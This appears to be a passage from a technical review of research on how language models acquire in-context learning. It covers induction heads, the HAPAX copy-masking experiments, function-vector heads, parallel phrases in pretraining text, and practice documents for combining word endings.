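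Both 1-billion-parameter models failed about four questions in five, and both scored under 10% on several tasks. Differences between them may not hold for models that can do the tasks well.

The random-masking control doesn't help explain the abstractive results, because the team stopped it at step 5,000 and abstractive accuracy had only begun to rise around step 3,000 in the seeds with reported timing. A full-length control would show whether the HAPAX model's lead on translation and word forms comes from leaving repeated pairs in particular out of the loss, or whether leaving out a random third of the tokens and giving the rest more weight has the same effect.

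Şahin and colleagues also looked for the heads that might be doing the abstractive work. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, found that function-vector heads are the main drivers of few-shot learning in finished models, and these heads formed in the HAPAX models too. The ordinary model depended more on its previous-token heads. Removing the two strongest after training brought its accuracy close to zero, while the HAPAX models lost accuracy more gradually as the team removed more of them.

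### What the model lost on extractive tasks

The HAPAX models were clearly worse on extractive tasks, where the answer is in the prompt. Averaged over 28 of these tasks, the ordinary model scored about 51% and the HAPAX model about 30% at 1 billion parameters. At 2.8 billion, the scores were about 49% and 31%, and the ordinary model was significantly better on every task.

At the smaller size, accuracy fell much more on some tasks than on others. Accuracy at picking the first of three listed words fell from about 95% to 19%, below the rate for choosing among the three at random. But the HAPAX model was nearly as good as the ordinary one at finding the colour in a list of animals, at 60% against 63%. Şahin and colleagues treat the overall fall as confirmation that they suppressed copying. It also suggests that the damage spread beyond the pairs they masked. In these prompts, the answer repeats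 a single word from the list, but it follows a colon instead of the word that preceded it in the list. The pair is therefore usually new, so the rule leaves such repeats in the loss. Either the model had become less likely to repeat words in general, or the masked pairs normally help it learn this looser kind of copying.

### What the in-context learning score measures

The HAPAX models also allow a test of how well the in-context learning score measures in-context learning. In ordinary training, the score jumped to a peak of 0.45 nats and then stayed at about 0.42 in the additional seeds. In the HAPAX models, it stayed near zero until step 1,800 and then became negative, meaning that they predicted the 500th token worse than the 50th. By this measure, the HAPAX models had no in-context learning, yet they did as well as the ordinary models on the abstractive tasks.

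A small calculation shows how copying can dominate the score. The 500th token is more likely to complete a repeated pair than the 50th, simply because more text has come before it. Let $r_n$ be the share of texts in which the $n$th token completes a repeated pair. Suppose the average loss is $C$ on such tokens and $N$ on all others, at both positions. Then

$$L(50) - L(500) = (r_{500} - r_{50})(N - C)$$

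The table uses invented numbers, with 10% of repeated pairs at position 50 and 30% at position 500.

| Model | Loss on repeated pairs ($C$) | Loss on other tokens ($N$) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can't copy | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Copies well | 1.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 |
| Has learned to avoid repeats | 3.5 | 3.0 | −0.1 |

The score goes from 0 to 0.4 and then below zero, although the models predict everything else equally well. The ordinary and HAPAX models differ in much the same way.

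To test this on real models, Şahin and colleagues recalculated the score using only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token completes a repeated pair. On these texts, the ordinary model's score no longer jumped but rose gradually through training, as did the HAPAX model's. An earlier version of the paper gave the HAPAX model a slight lead, but *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* reports no statistically significant difference between the two. The sudden rise that Olsson and colleagues took as the start of in-context learning therefore comes mostly from repeated pairs, and models learn slowly to use context for other predictions, with or without many induction heads.

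The recalculated score probably understates how much the models gain from context. By position 500, most of the common token pairs in a text have already appeared, so the tokens that pass the filter there tend to be more unusual, and therefore harder to predict, than those that pass it at position 50. This affects both models, so the comparison between them still holds.

On ordinary text, the HAPAX model had a higher overall validation loss than the ordinary model because it predicted repeated text less well. Its loss was slightly lower on tokens that copying can't predict, at both the 50th and the 500th positions, perhaps because those tokens had more weight in its training.

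The in-context learning score is limited even as a measure of copying. In *Language Models "Grok" to Copy*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2024) trained models with 162 million parameters and tested them on a harder copying task. Each prompt contained 50 random sequences of about 18 tokens, followed by the first 12 tokens of one of them, which the model had to complete. The score stopped rising after about 1.85 billion training tokens, at 0.5 nats with the sign convention used here. Accuracy on the task stayed low until 10 billion tokens and then surged at 15 billion. So the score shows when a model begins to use ordinary repetition, but it doesn't measure later improvement in retrieving one particular sequence from a long context. Lv and colleagues interpreted the flat score as a sign that copying on the training text was already as good as it would get.

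Researchers still use the score. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) averages the loss over positions 40 to 60 and subtracts the average over positions 490 to 510, which reduces noise. It also compares each model's loss with that of a baseline of the same size, position by position, so that worse prediction of early tokens can't be mistaken for better use of context. Neither step separates repeated pairs from other tokens. An experiment that changes how much a model copies would also need to separate them, because otherwise the treatment changes the score directly.

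### Where the remaining prefix matching comes from

One HAPAX head in the main run attended to the induction target almost all the time, although the loss excluded every token it could have helped to copy. Şahin and colleagues suspect that previous-token heads are responsible. These heads are useful for other purposes, such as joining the pieces of a word that the tokeniser has split. They write the previous token's identity into the residual stream, where a later head may match on it by accident.

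They tested this by patching, which means copying activations from one model into another. They copied the output of layer 4 from the ordinary model at step 5,000 into the same model before training, when all the later layers still had random weights. Layer 4 contains the model's first strong previous-token head, and no strong induction heads had formed in it or in earlier layers by step 5,000. The highest prefix-matching score among the heads rose from 0.076 to 0.122.

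The three heads with the highest scores after patching were also among the top five in the fully trained ordinary model. Two of the three strongest prefix-matching heads in the fully trained HAPAX model also scored higher after the patch, including the one that attended to the target almost perfectly. The HAPAX and ordinary models started from the same random weights, which may have given these heads an early advantage. This agrees with Singh and colleagues' finding that the head that learned fastest on its own was also the first to emerge in the full network.

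The result shows little more than a bias at initialisation. A score of 0.122 is far below the 0.8 or more that strong induction heads reach, so something in training must have amplified the bias. The patched layer came from a network trained from the same initial weights as the untrained layers above it, and sharing initial weights made a large difference in Singh and colleagues' tests with frozen layers. Patching in a layer from a different seed would show whether any previous-token information produces the effect or only information in a form that these particular heads happen to read.

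The masking rule itself may train part of the remaining prefix matching into the HAPAX model. On tokens that count toward the loss, the token that followed last time is never the right answer, so a head that finds it can lower the loss by making it less likely, as six of the model's top ten did. The neutral mask would test this, because heads would gain nothing from finding the earlier continuation, either to copy it or to rule it out.

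## Whether other in-context abilities grow out of induction heads

The HAPAX models learned abstractive tasks with very few induction heads, but a model trained in the ordinary way may learn them differently. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt conjecture that induction heads form first and that some of them later turn into heads that carry information about the task. Most of the evidence for this comes from the same paper. If the conjecture is right, blocking induction heads should delay the later ability. Researchers can check the order of events and the change of role by watching an ordinary training run, but they need an intervention to test whether the later ability depends on induction heads.

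### Function-vector heads and few-shot accuracy

Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", a model has to work out that the task is naming capitals before it can answer "Cairo". Function-vector heads carry this information. Adding these heads' combined output to a run whose prompt has no useful examples makes most models perform the task.

To find these heads, Yin and Steinhardt average the output of a head $a$ over many prompts for one task, which gives $\bar a$. They then shuffle the answers among the examples, so that the prompt $\tilde p$ no longer shows the task, and run the model on it with and without the head's output replaced by the average:

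$$S_{FV}(a) = f(\tilde p \mid a := \bar a)[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$

Here $f(\cdot)[y]$ is the model's output for the correct answer $y$. A high score means the head's average output restores some of what was lost by shuffling the examples.

They applied this test and a prefix-matching test to 12 finished models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, and took the top 2% of heads on each. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. But the scores are related, since in most models the function-vector heads ranked at about the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, and the induction heads ranked about as high for function vectors.

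The ablations used 19 tasks with ten solved examples each. Removing function-vector heads lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing induction heads, and the gap grew with model size. Yin and Steinhardt then repeated the test but left in place any head that ranked in the top 2% for the other type. In models with more than a billion parameters, removing induction heads then lowered accuracy about as little as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered it a lot. In the smallest model, the two types mattered about equally.

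The in-context learning score, by contrast, depended more on induction heads than on function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, though the difference was smaller in larger models. This fits the HAPAX finding that the score mostly reflects copying.

*Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, by Crosbie and Shutova, reaches a different conclusion about few-shot learning in trained models. They ablated induction heads and saw performance fall on abstract pattern recognition and standard language tasks. Blocking only the heads' attention to the induction targets lowered performance at least as much as removing the heads. They conclude that the matching itself is essential and that it is "fuzzy", working on similar tokens as well as identical ones.

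Yin and Steinhardt's explanation is that such ablations also remove heads that act as function-vector heads. The attention-blocking test targets only the induction pattern, but few-shot prompts still make the two kinds of head hard to separate. In the example about capitals, the final colon also appears earlier, followed by "Athens" and "Beijing". An induction head therefore attends to those answers, and a head that infers the task from the examples would plausibly attend to them too. Using a different separator in every example would help separate the two, because no exact match would then lead to the answers.

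The kind of task probably explains part of the disagreement too. *A Circuit for Predicting Hierarchical Structure In-Context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) used sequences of random tokens in which a token's successor depends on the block it belongs to. Zeroing all the induction heads reduced models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters to chance performance and severely damaged one with 3 billion, while removing as many other heads had little effect. Some induction heads in later layers had learned to attend only to successors from the right kind of block. When the team ablated a previous-token head in the layer before one of these heads, the induction head still attended to successors but could hardly pick the right one.

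Fully formed induction heads do more than the literal copying rule requires, and models need them when the answer continues a pattern in the prompt. For tasks such as naming a country's capital, the evidence suggests that models rely more on function-vector heads. Neither result shows how the heads formed.

### Which heads form first

Yin and Steinhardt measured induction scores and function-vector scores in eight snapshots of each of seven Pythia models, which trained for 143,000 steps. Induction heads appeared around step 1,000 in every model. Function-vector scores began to rise around step 16,000 and kept rising slowly to the end.

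Induction heads appear before the other in-context abilities, as we would expect if those abilities grew out of them. But the seven models share a design and much of their training recipe, so their agreement is weaker evidence than seven independent results would be. The timing is also only approximate, because it comes from eight snapshots.

The accuracy curves fit less well. Few-shot accuracy started to improve when the induction heads appeared, about 15,000 steps before the function-vector scores rose. Copying labels from the examples could explain some of this early gain, but probably not all of it. Şahin and colleagues trained their 1-billion-parameter models with Pythia's settings, so their steps are the same size. In the seeds with reported timing, accuracy on abstractive tasks with the answer excluded began to rise at around step 3,000. Either models can first succeed at abstractive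 tasks without function-vector heads, or weak function-vector heads contribute well before they show up in the average score of the top heads.

### Heads that seem to change their role

Tracking individual heads through training provides evidence that some induction heads turn into function-vector heads. Many of the heads that ended with the highest function-vector scores had high induction scores early in training, comparable to those of dedicated induction heads. Their induction scores then fell as their function-vector scores rose. Yin and Steinhardt found no function-vector head that turned into an induction head.

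They consider two explanations. Heads may learn induction first, then abandon it once they learn something more effective. Alternatively, these heads may do several jobs at once, and their induction scores may fall only because their attention spreads over more places. They lean towards the first explanation, because removing function-vector heads with low induction scores still does serious damage, which is hard to explain under the second. They acknowledge that some function-vector heads never had a high induction score, so not all of them can have started as induction heads.

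The case is weaker still because the analysis starts from the heads that became function-vector heads and looks back at their history, without comparing them with other heads in the same layers. If 8 of a model's 20 function-vector heads had once been induction heads, but so had 40% of all the heads in those layers, then former induction heads were no more likely than other heads to become function-vector heads. A better test would be to follow all the early induction heads forward and check whether they became function-vector heads more often than other heads in the same layers.

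Heads change from induction heads to function-vector heads but not the reverse. This is also less informative than it looks, because function-vector scores are low until long after induction heads have formed, so hardly any head could have been a function-vector head first.

### What blocking induction heads did to the later ability

Yin and Steinhardt suggested testing this by removing induction heads during training, but left that to future work. HAPAX comes closest to that test, and its result goes against the prediction, since abstractive accuracy began to rise at about the same time with and without the usual burst of induction heads. According to *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, function-vector heads remained causally important for abstractive tasks in the HAPAX models, and concept heads, which copy whole words or ideas rather than single tokens, also developed.

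This is good evidence about the start of the ability, but weaker evidence about the long rise that followed in Pythia. The main HAPAX run stopped at step 19,900, soon after the point where Yin and Steinhardt saw function-vector scores begin to climb, and the larger models stopped at step 25,000. If induction heads mainly help function-vector heads strengthen later in training, these runs were too short to show it.

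### A task that copying can't solve

In *Beyond Induction Heads*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied how a model develops a circuit for inferring the task in a setting where matching and copying would not help. They made three tasks, each a different random assignment of 32 labels to 64 items. Every prompt shows four items with their labels under one task, then a different fifth item without its label. The model has to work out which task applies and recall the fifth item's label under it. The network has two attention layers followed by an MLP.

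Accuracy rose in three steps, and the attention patterns changed at each one.

| Phase | Accuracy | What the network uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30–40% | Only the new item; it ignores the examples |
| 2 | About 75% | The new item and the labels in the examples, without the items they belong to |
| 3 | 100% | Each example as an item joined to its label |

In the first phase the network knows the possible labels for the item and more or less guesses among the three tasks. It is less obvious why labels alone should help in the second. Minegishi and colleagues explain it with a simpler version that has two tasks and $K$ items, each with its own label. The new item then has two candidate labels. The correct one belongs to that item alone, so it can't appear among the examples. If one of the candidates does appear there, it must be the wrong one. This happens with probability $4/(K-1)$, and a network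 that guesses the rest of the time has an accuracy of

$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2}{K-1}$$

or 75% with nine items and 53% with 64. The accuracy of trained networks closely followed the theory. (The 75% in the table comes from the version with three tasks, which this formula doesn't cover.) The trick is the same one that gives the HAPAX models an advantage when the test excludes the answer from the examples, so a model can score well above chance on an abstractive task before it has worked out what the task is.

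The final circuit shares a part with the induction circuit. It joins each item to its label, as a previous-token head does, and the second layer then reads the joined pairs. But the network formed this circuit without first forming an induction head. The same network does form a standard induction head when there is a single task and the new item always appears among the examples.

Task inference can therefore develop without induction heads, at least when there are three tasks and copying never helps during training. In ordinary text, both copying and inferring the task help, and induction heads might then make task inference easier to learn. The set-up could test this, because the experimenter controls how often the new item appears among the examples. If networks trained on copying beforehand learned to infer the task sooner, that would support the stepping-stone idea in a way that Yin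 and Steinhardt's curves can't.

With several heads per layer, accuracy rose more smoothly, and different heads learned different circuits in parallel. The attention measures still changed abruptly, so a smooth rise in abstractive accuracy does not prove that the underlying circuits formed gradually.

### Shared parts without descent

In networks that Singh and colleagues studied in 2025, induction formed faster when the team supplied a second layer trained for a rival strategy, which relies on each character's usual label. This shows that two strategies can share parts even when neither is an early version of the other.

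The two strategies also compete. Induction emerged and later faded as the network shifted towards the rival strategy. Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition" and capture it in a small mathematical model. The model led them to change the data so that the drawing in the query matched the drawing of the same character earlier in the sequence. With this change, the long-run bias towards the rival strategy disappeared and induction persisted.

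Yin and Steinhardt describe heads whose induction scores rise and then fall during training. In Singh and colleagues' networks, a similar rise and fall came from competition between ways of solving the same task. A head that loses its induction behaviour and later develops another may have lost the first through such competition, and its earlier learning may not have helped it develop the second.

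### Parallel phrases in the training text

If exact repeats don't teach a model to use examples, something else in ordinary text must. In *Parallel Structures in Pre-training Data Yield In-Context Learning*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024; not the Chen who led the work on syntax heads) suggest pairs of phrases that follow the same template within one stretch of text, such as "mortality rates again in 2015" and "infant mortality in 2013". Each pair is a little like two solved examples of one task.

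To find such pairs, they take a trained model with weights $w$, make one training step on the earlier phrase, which gives weights $w_f$, and check how much better the model now predicts the last token $x$ of the later phrase after its beginning $c$:

$$\alpha = \log p(x \mid c;\, w_f) - \log p(x \mid c;\, w)$$

A large $\alpha$ suggests the two phrases follow the same pattern. To save compute, each step uses a batch of 128 earlier phrases, and the resulting scores correlate with the exact ones at 0.71.

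Chen and colleagues then replaced the last token of the highest-scoring later phrases with a random token and continued training GPT-2 models with 117 million to 1.6 billion parameters on the altered text. They replaced between 5% and 20% in different runs. As a control, they replaced the same number of tokens at random positions. They tested the models on nine simple tasks with 64 to 128 examples in the prompt and measured how far their accuracy exceeded guessing.

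Replacing the ends of parallel phrases lowered this accuracy by a relative 51.1%, averaged over model sizes, while random replacement lowered it by 1.5%. The fall was still 37.9% when the replacement spared exact repeats, which are pairs that end in the same two tokens. The table gives the results for the two middle sizes, in percentage points above guessing. One of the nine tasks, changing verb forms (such as "fly" to "flew"), is clearly abstractive.

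| Tokens replaced | Medium, all tasks | Medium, verb forms | Large, all tasks | Large, verb forms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.8 | 55.7 | 38.6 | 51.1 |
| Random positions | 34.9 | 55.4 | 42.6 | 60.4 |
| Ends of parallel phrases, exact repeats spared | 20.8 | 38.4 | 28.6 | 42.2 |
| Ends of parallel phrases, exact repeats included | 16.7 | 28.2 | 24.3 | 29.5 |

The damaged models had lost the ability to pick up a task from the prompt, but they could still do the tasks. After fine-tuning on 128 examples of each task, the large damaged model scored 59.6%, against 60.0% for the model with random replacements.

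This result is mostly compatible with HAPAX, where leaving repeats out of the loss did not harm abstractive tasks. HAPAX removed the training signal from exact repeats but kept the looser parallels, whereas the third row of the table removes the looser parallels and keeps the exact repeats. Abstractive ability survived in HAPAX and suffered in the third row, as one would expect if models learn it mainly from the looser parallels.

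The results in the last row are harder to reconcile. When Chen and colleagues also replaced exact repeats, scores on verb forms fell by a further 10 to 13 points, whereas the HAPAX models did better than ordinary ones on word forms, by nearly 10 points at 1 billion parameters. The most likely reason is that the two studies removed repeats differently. HAPAX leaves repeated tokens out of the loss, but Chen and colleagues replace them with random tokens and train on those, so the model learns that when earlier text suggests a continuation, the next token is random. The model could respond by relying less on context in general.

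Performance on a copying task fell by 81.8% even when the exact repeats were intact, which points to the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues take this as a sign that models generalise between different kinds of parallel, which is also possible. They chose replacement over masking to make the models unlearn what they already knew. A version that only masked the loss would show how much of the damage came from replacement.

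The models had also finished ordinary training before the treatment began, so they had presumably already formed induction heads. The experiment shows which text preserves few-shot ability, but is only indirect evidence about which text creates it.

### Closing the copy route and practising the alternative

Yang and colleagues studied an ability that develops much later than induction heads. A prompt in their test might define the endings "-il" for small, "-or" for big, "-um" for one and "-nak" for many, and show every combination but one on made-up words. The model must then give the form for "big many wug". The right answer is "wug-or-nak", but copying from the nearest example gives "wug-or-um".

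About a third of 17 fully trained models preferred the copied answer. Size didn't explain the difference, since Pythia-12B copied and the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B gave the right form. Yin and Steinhardt observed that Pythia models form induction heads early in training, so having these heads is not enough for a model to give the right form.

The gap was long in OLMo-2-7B, a model with public training snapshots. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the word in the question ("many") overtook the ending in the nearest example as the main influence on the model's choice. The model began to pick the right form more often than chance at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and it did not write the form unaided in 15% of cases until about 3.6 trillion. Olsson and colleagues' models had finished their phase change by 5 billion. In most of the other training histories where the ability developed, the question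 also became the main influence before accuracy rose. This order disappeared when the team fine-tuned a copying model directly on the task, so learning doesn't always follow it.

The 360-million-parameter model never wrote the right form, even under the attention penalty on its copy-favouring heads, so copying wasn't simply hiding a finished ability. A test on Pythia-2.8B supports this. Yang and colleagues replaced the outputs of the 16 heads with the highest induction scores, at the answer position, with outputs from other prompts. When the test supplied the start of the word, the model gave the right final ending 49% of the time, up from 18%, which shows that the heads had been pushing it towards the wrong answer. But when the model had to write the whole form itself, its success rate rose only from 5% to 11%, and it became worse at reproducing combinations that the prompt had shown.

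Practice worked much better. The team replaced 3% of the ordinary training text with synthetic practice documents containing definitions of endings, requests for combinations and the answers. None of the words or endings in these documents appear in the test. The table shows how often models wrote the right form after a further billion tokens, about 30 million of them from the practice documents. The smaller model has two runs per condition.

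| Continued training | 360 million parameters | 1.7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary text | 0%, 0% | 1.3% |
| Ordinary text, with the penalty on copy-favouring heads | 0%, 0% | Not run |
| 3% practice documents that ask for unshown combinations | 71%, 84% | 99.4% |
| 3% practice documents that ask only for shown combinations | 65%, 77% | Not run |

The larger model already scored 56% after the first 50 million tokens, about 1.5 million of which were practice. Real passages that define a term and use it later had no such effect, so the model has to answer questions that depend on definitions, not just see them. The skill carried over to versions of the test with codes or Quechua endings, but the team found no reliable gain on other tasks that require combining rules.

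This is strong evidence that suppressing copying doesn't by itself create the ability to combine definitions, and that a few million tokens of the right practice do. The ability may still depend on induction heads, because every model in these experiments had trained on trillions of tokens before the practice began and could have built the new skill on its existing heads. The last row of the table is also consistent with a connection. A model could answer in those documents by finding the requested combination on another word and copying its endings, yet the training also taught it to produce combinations it had never been shown.

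One experiment could combine the two lines of work by giving the same practice documents to a HAPAX model and to the ordinary model that started from the same weights, then comparing how much practice each needs to learn the new skill. If the skill builds on induction heads, the HAPAX model should need more.
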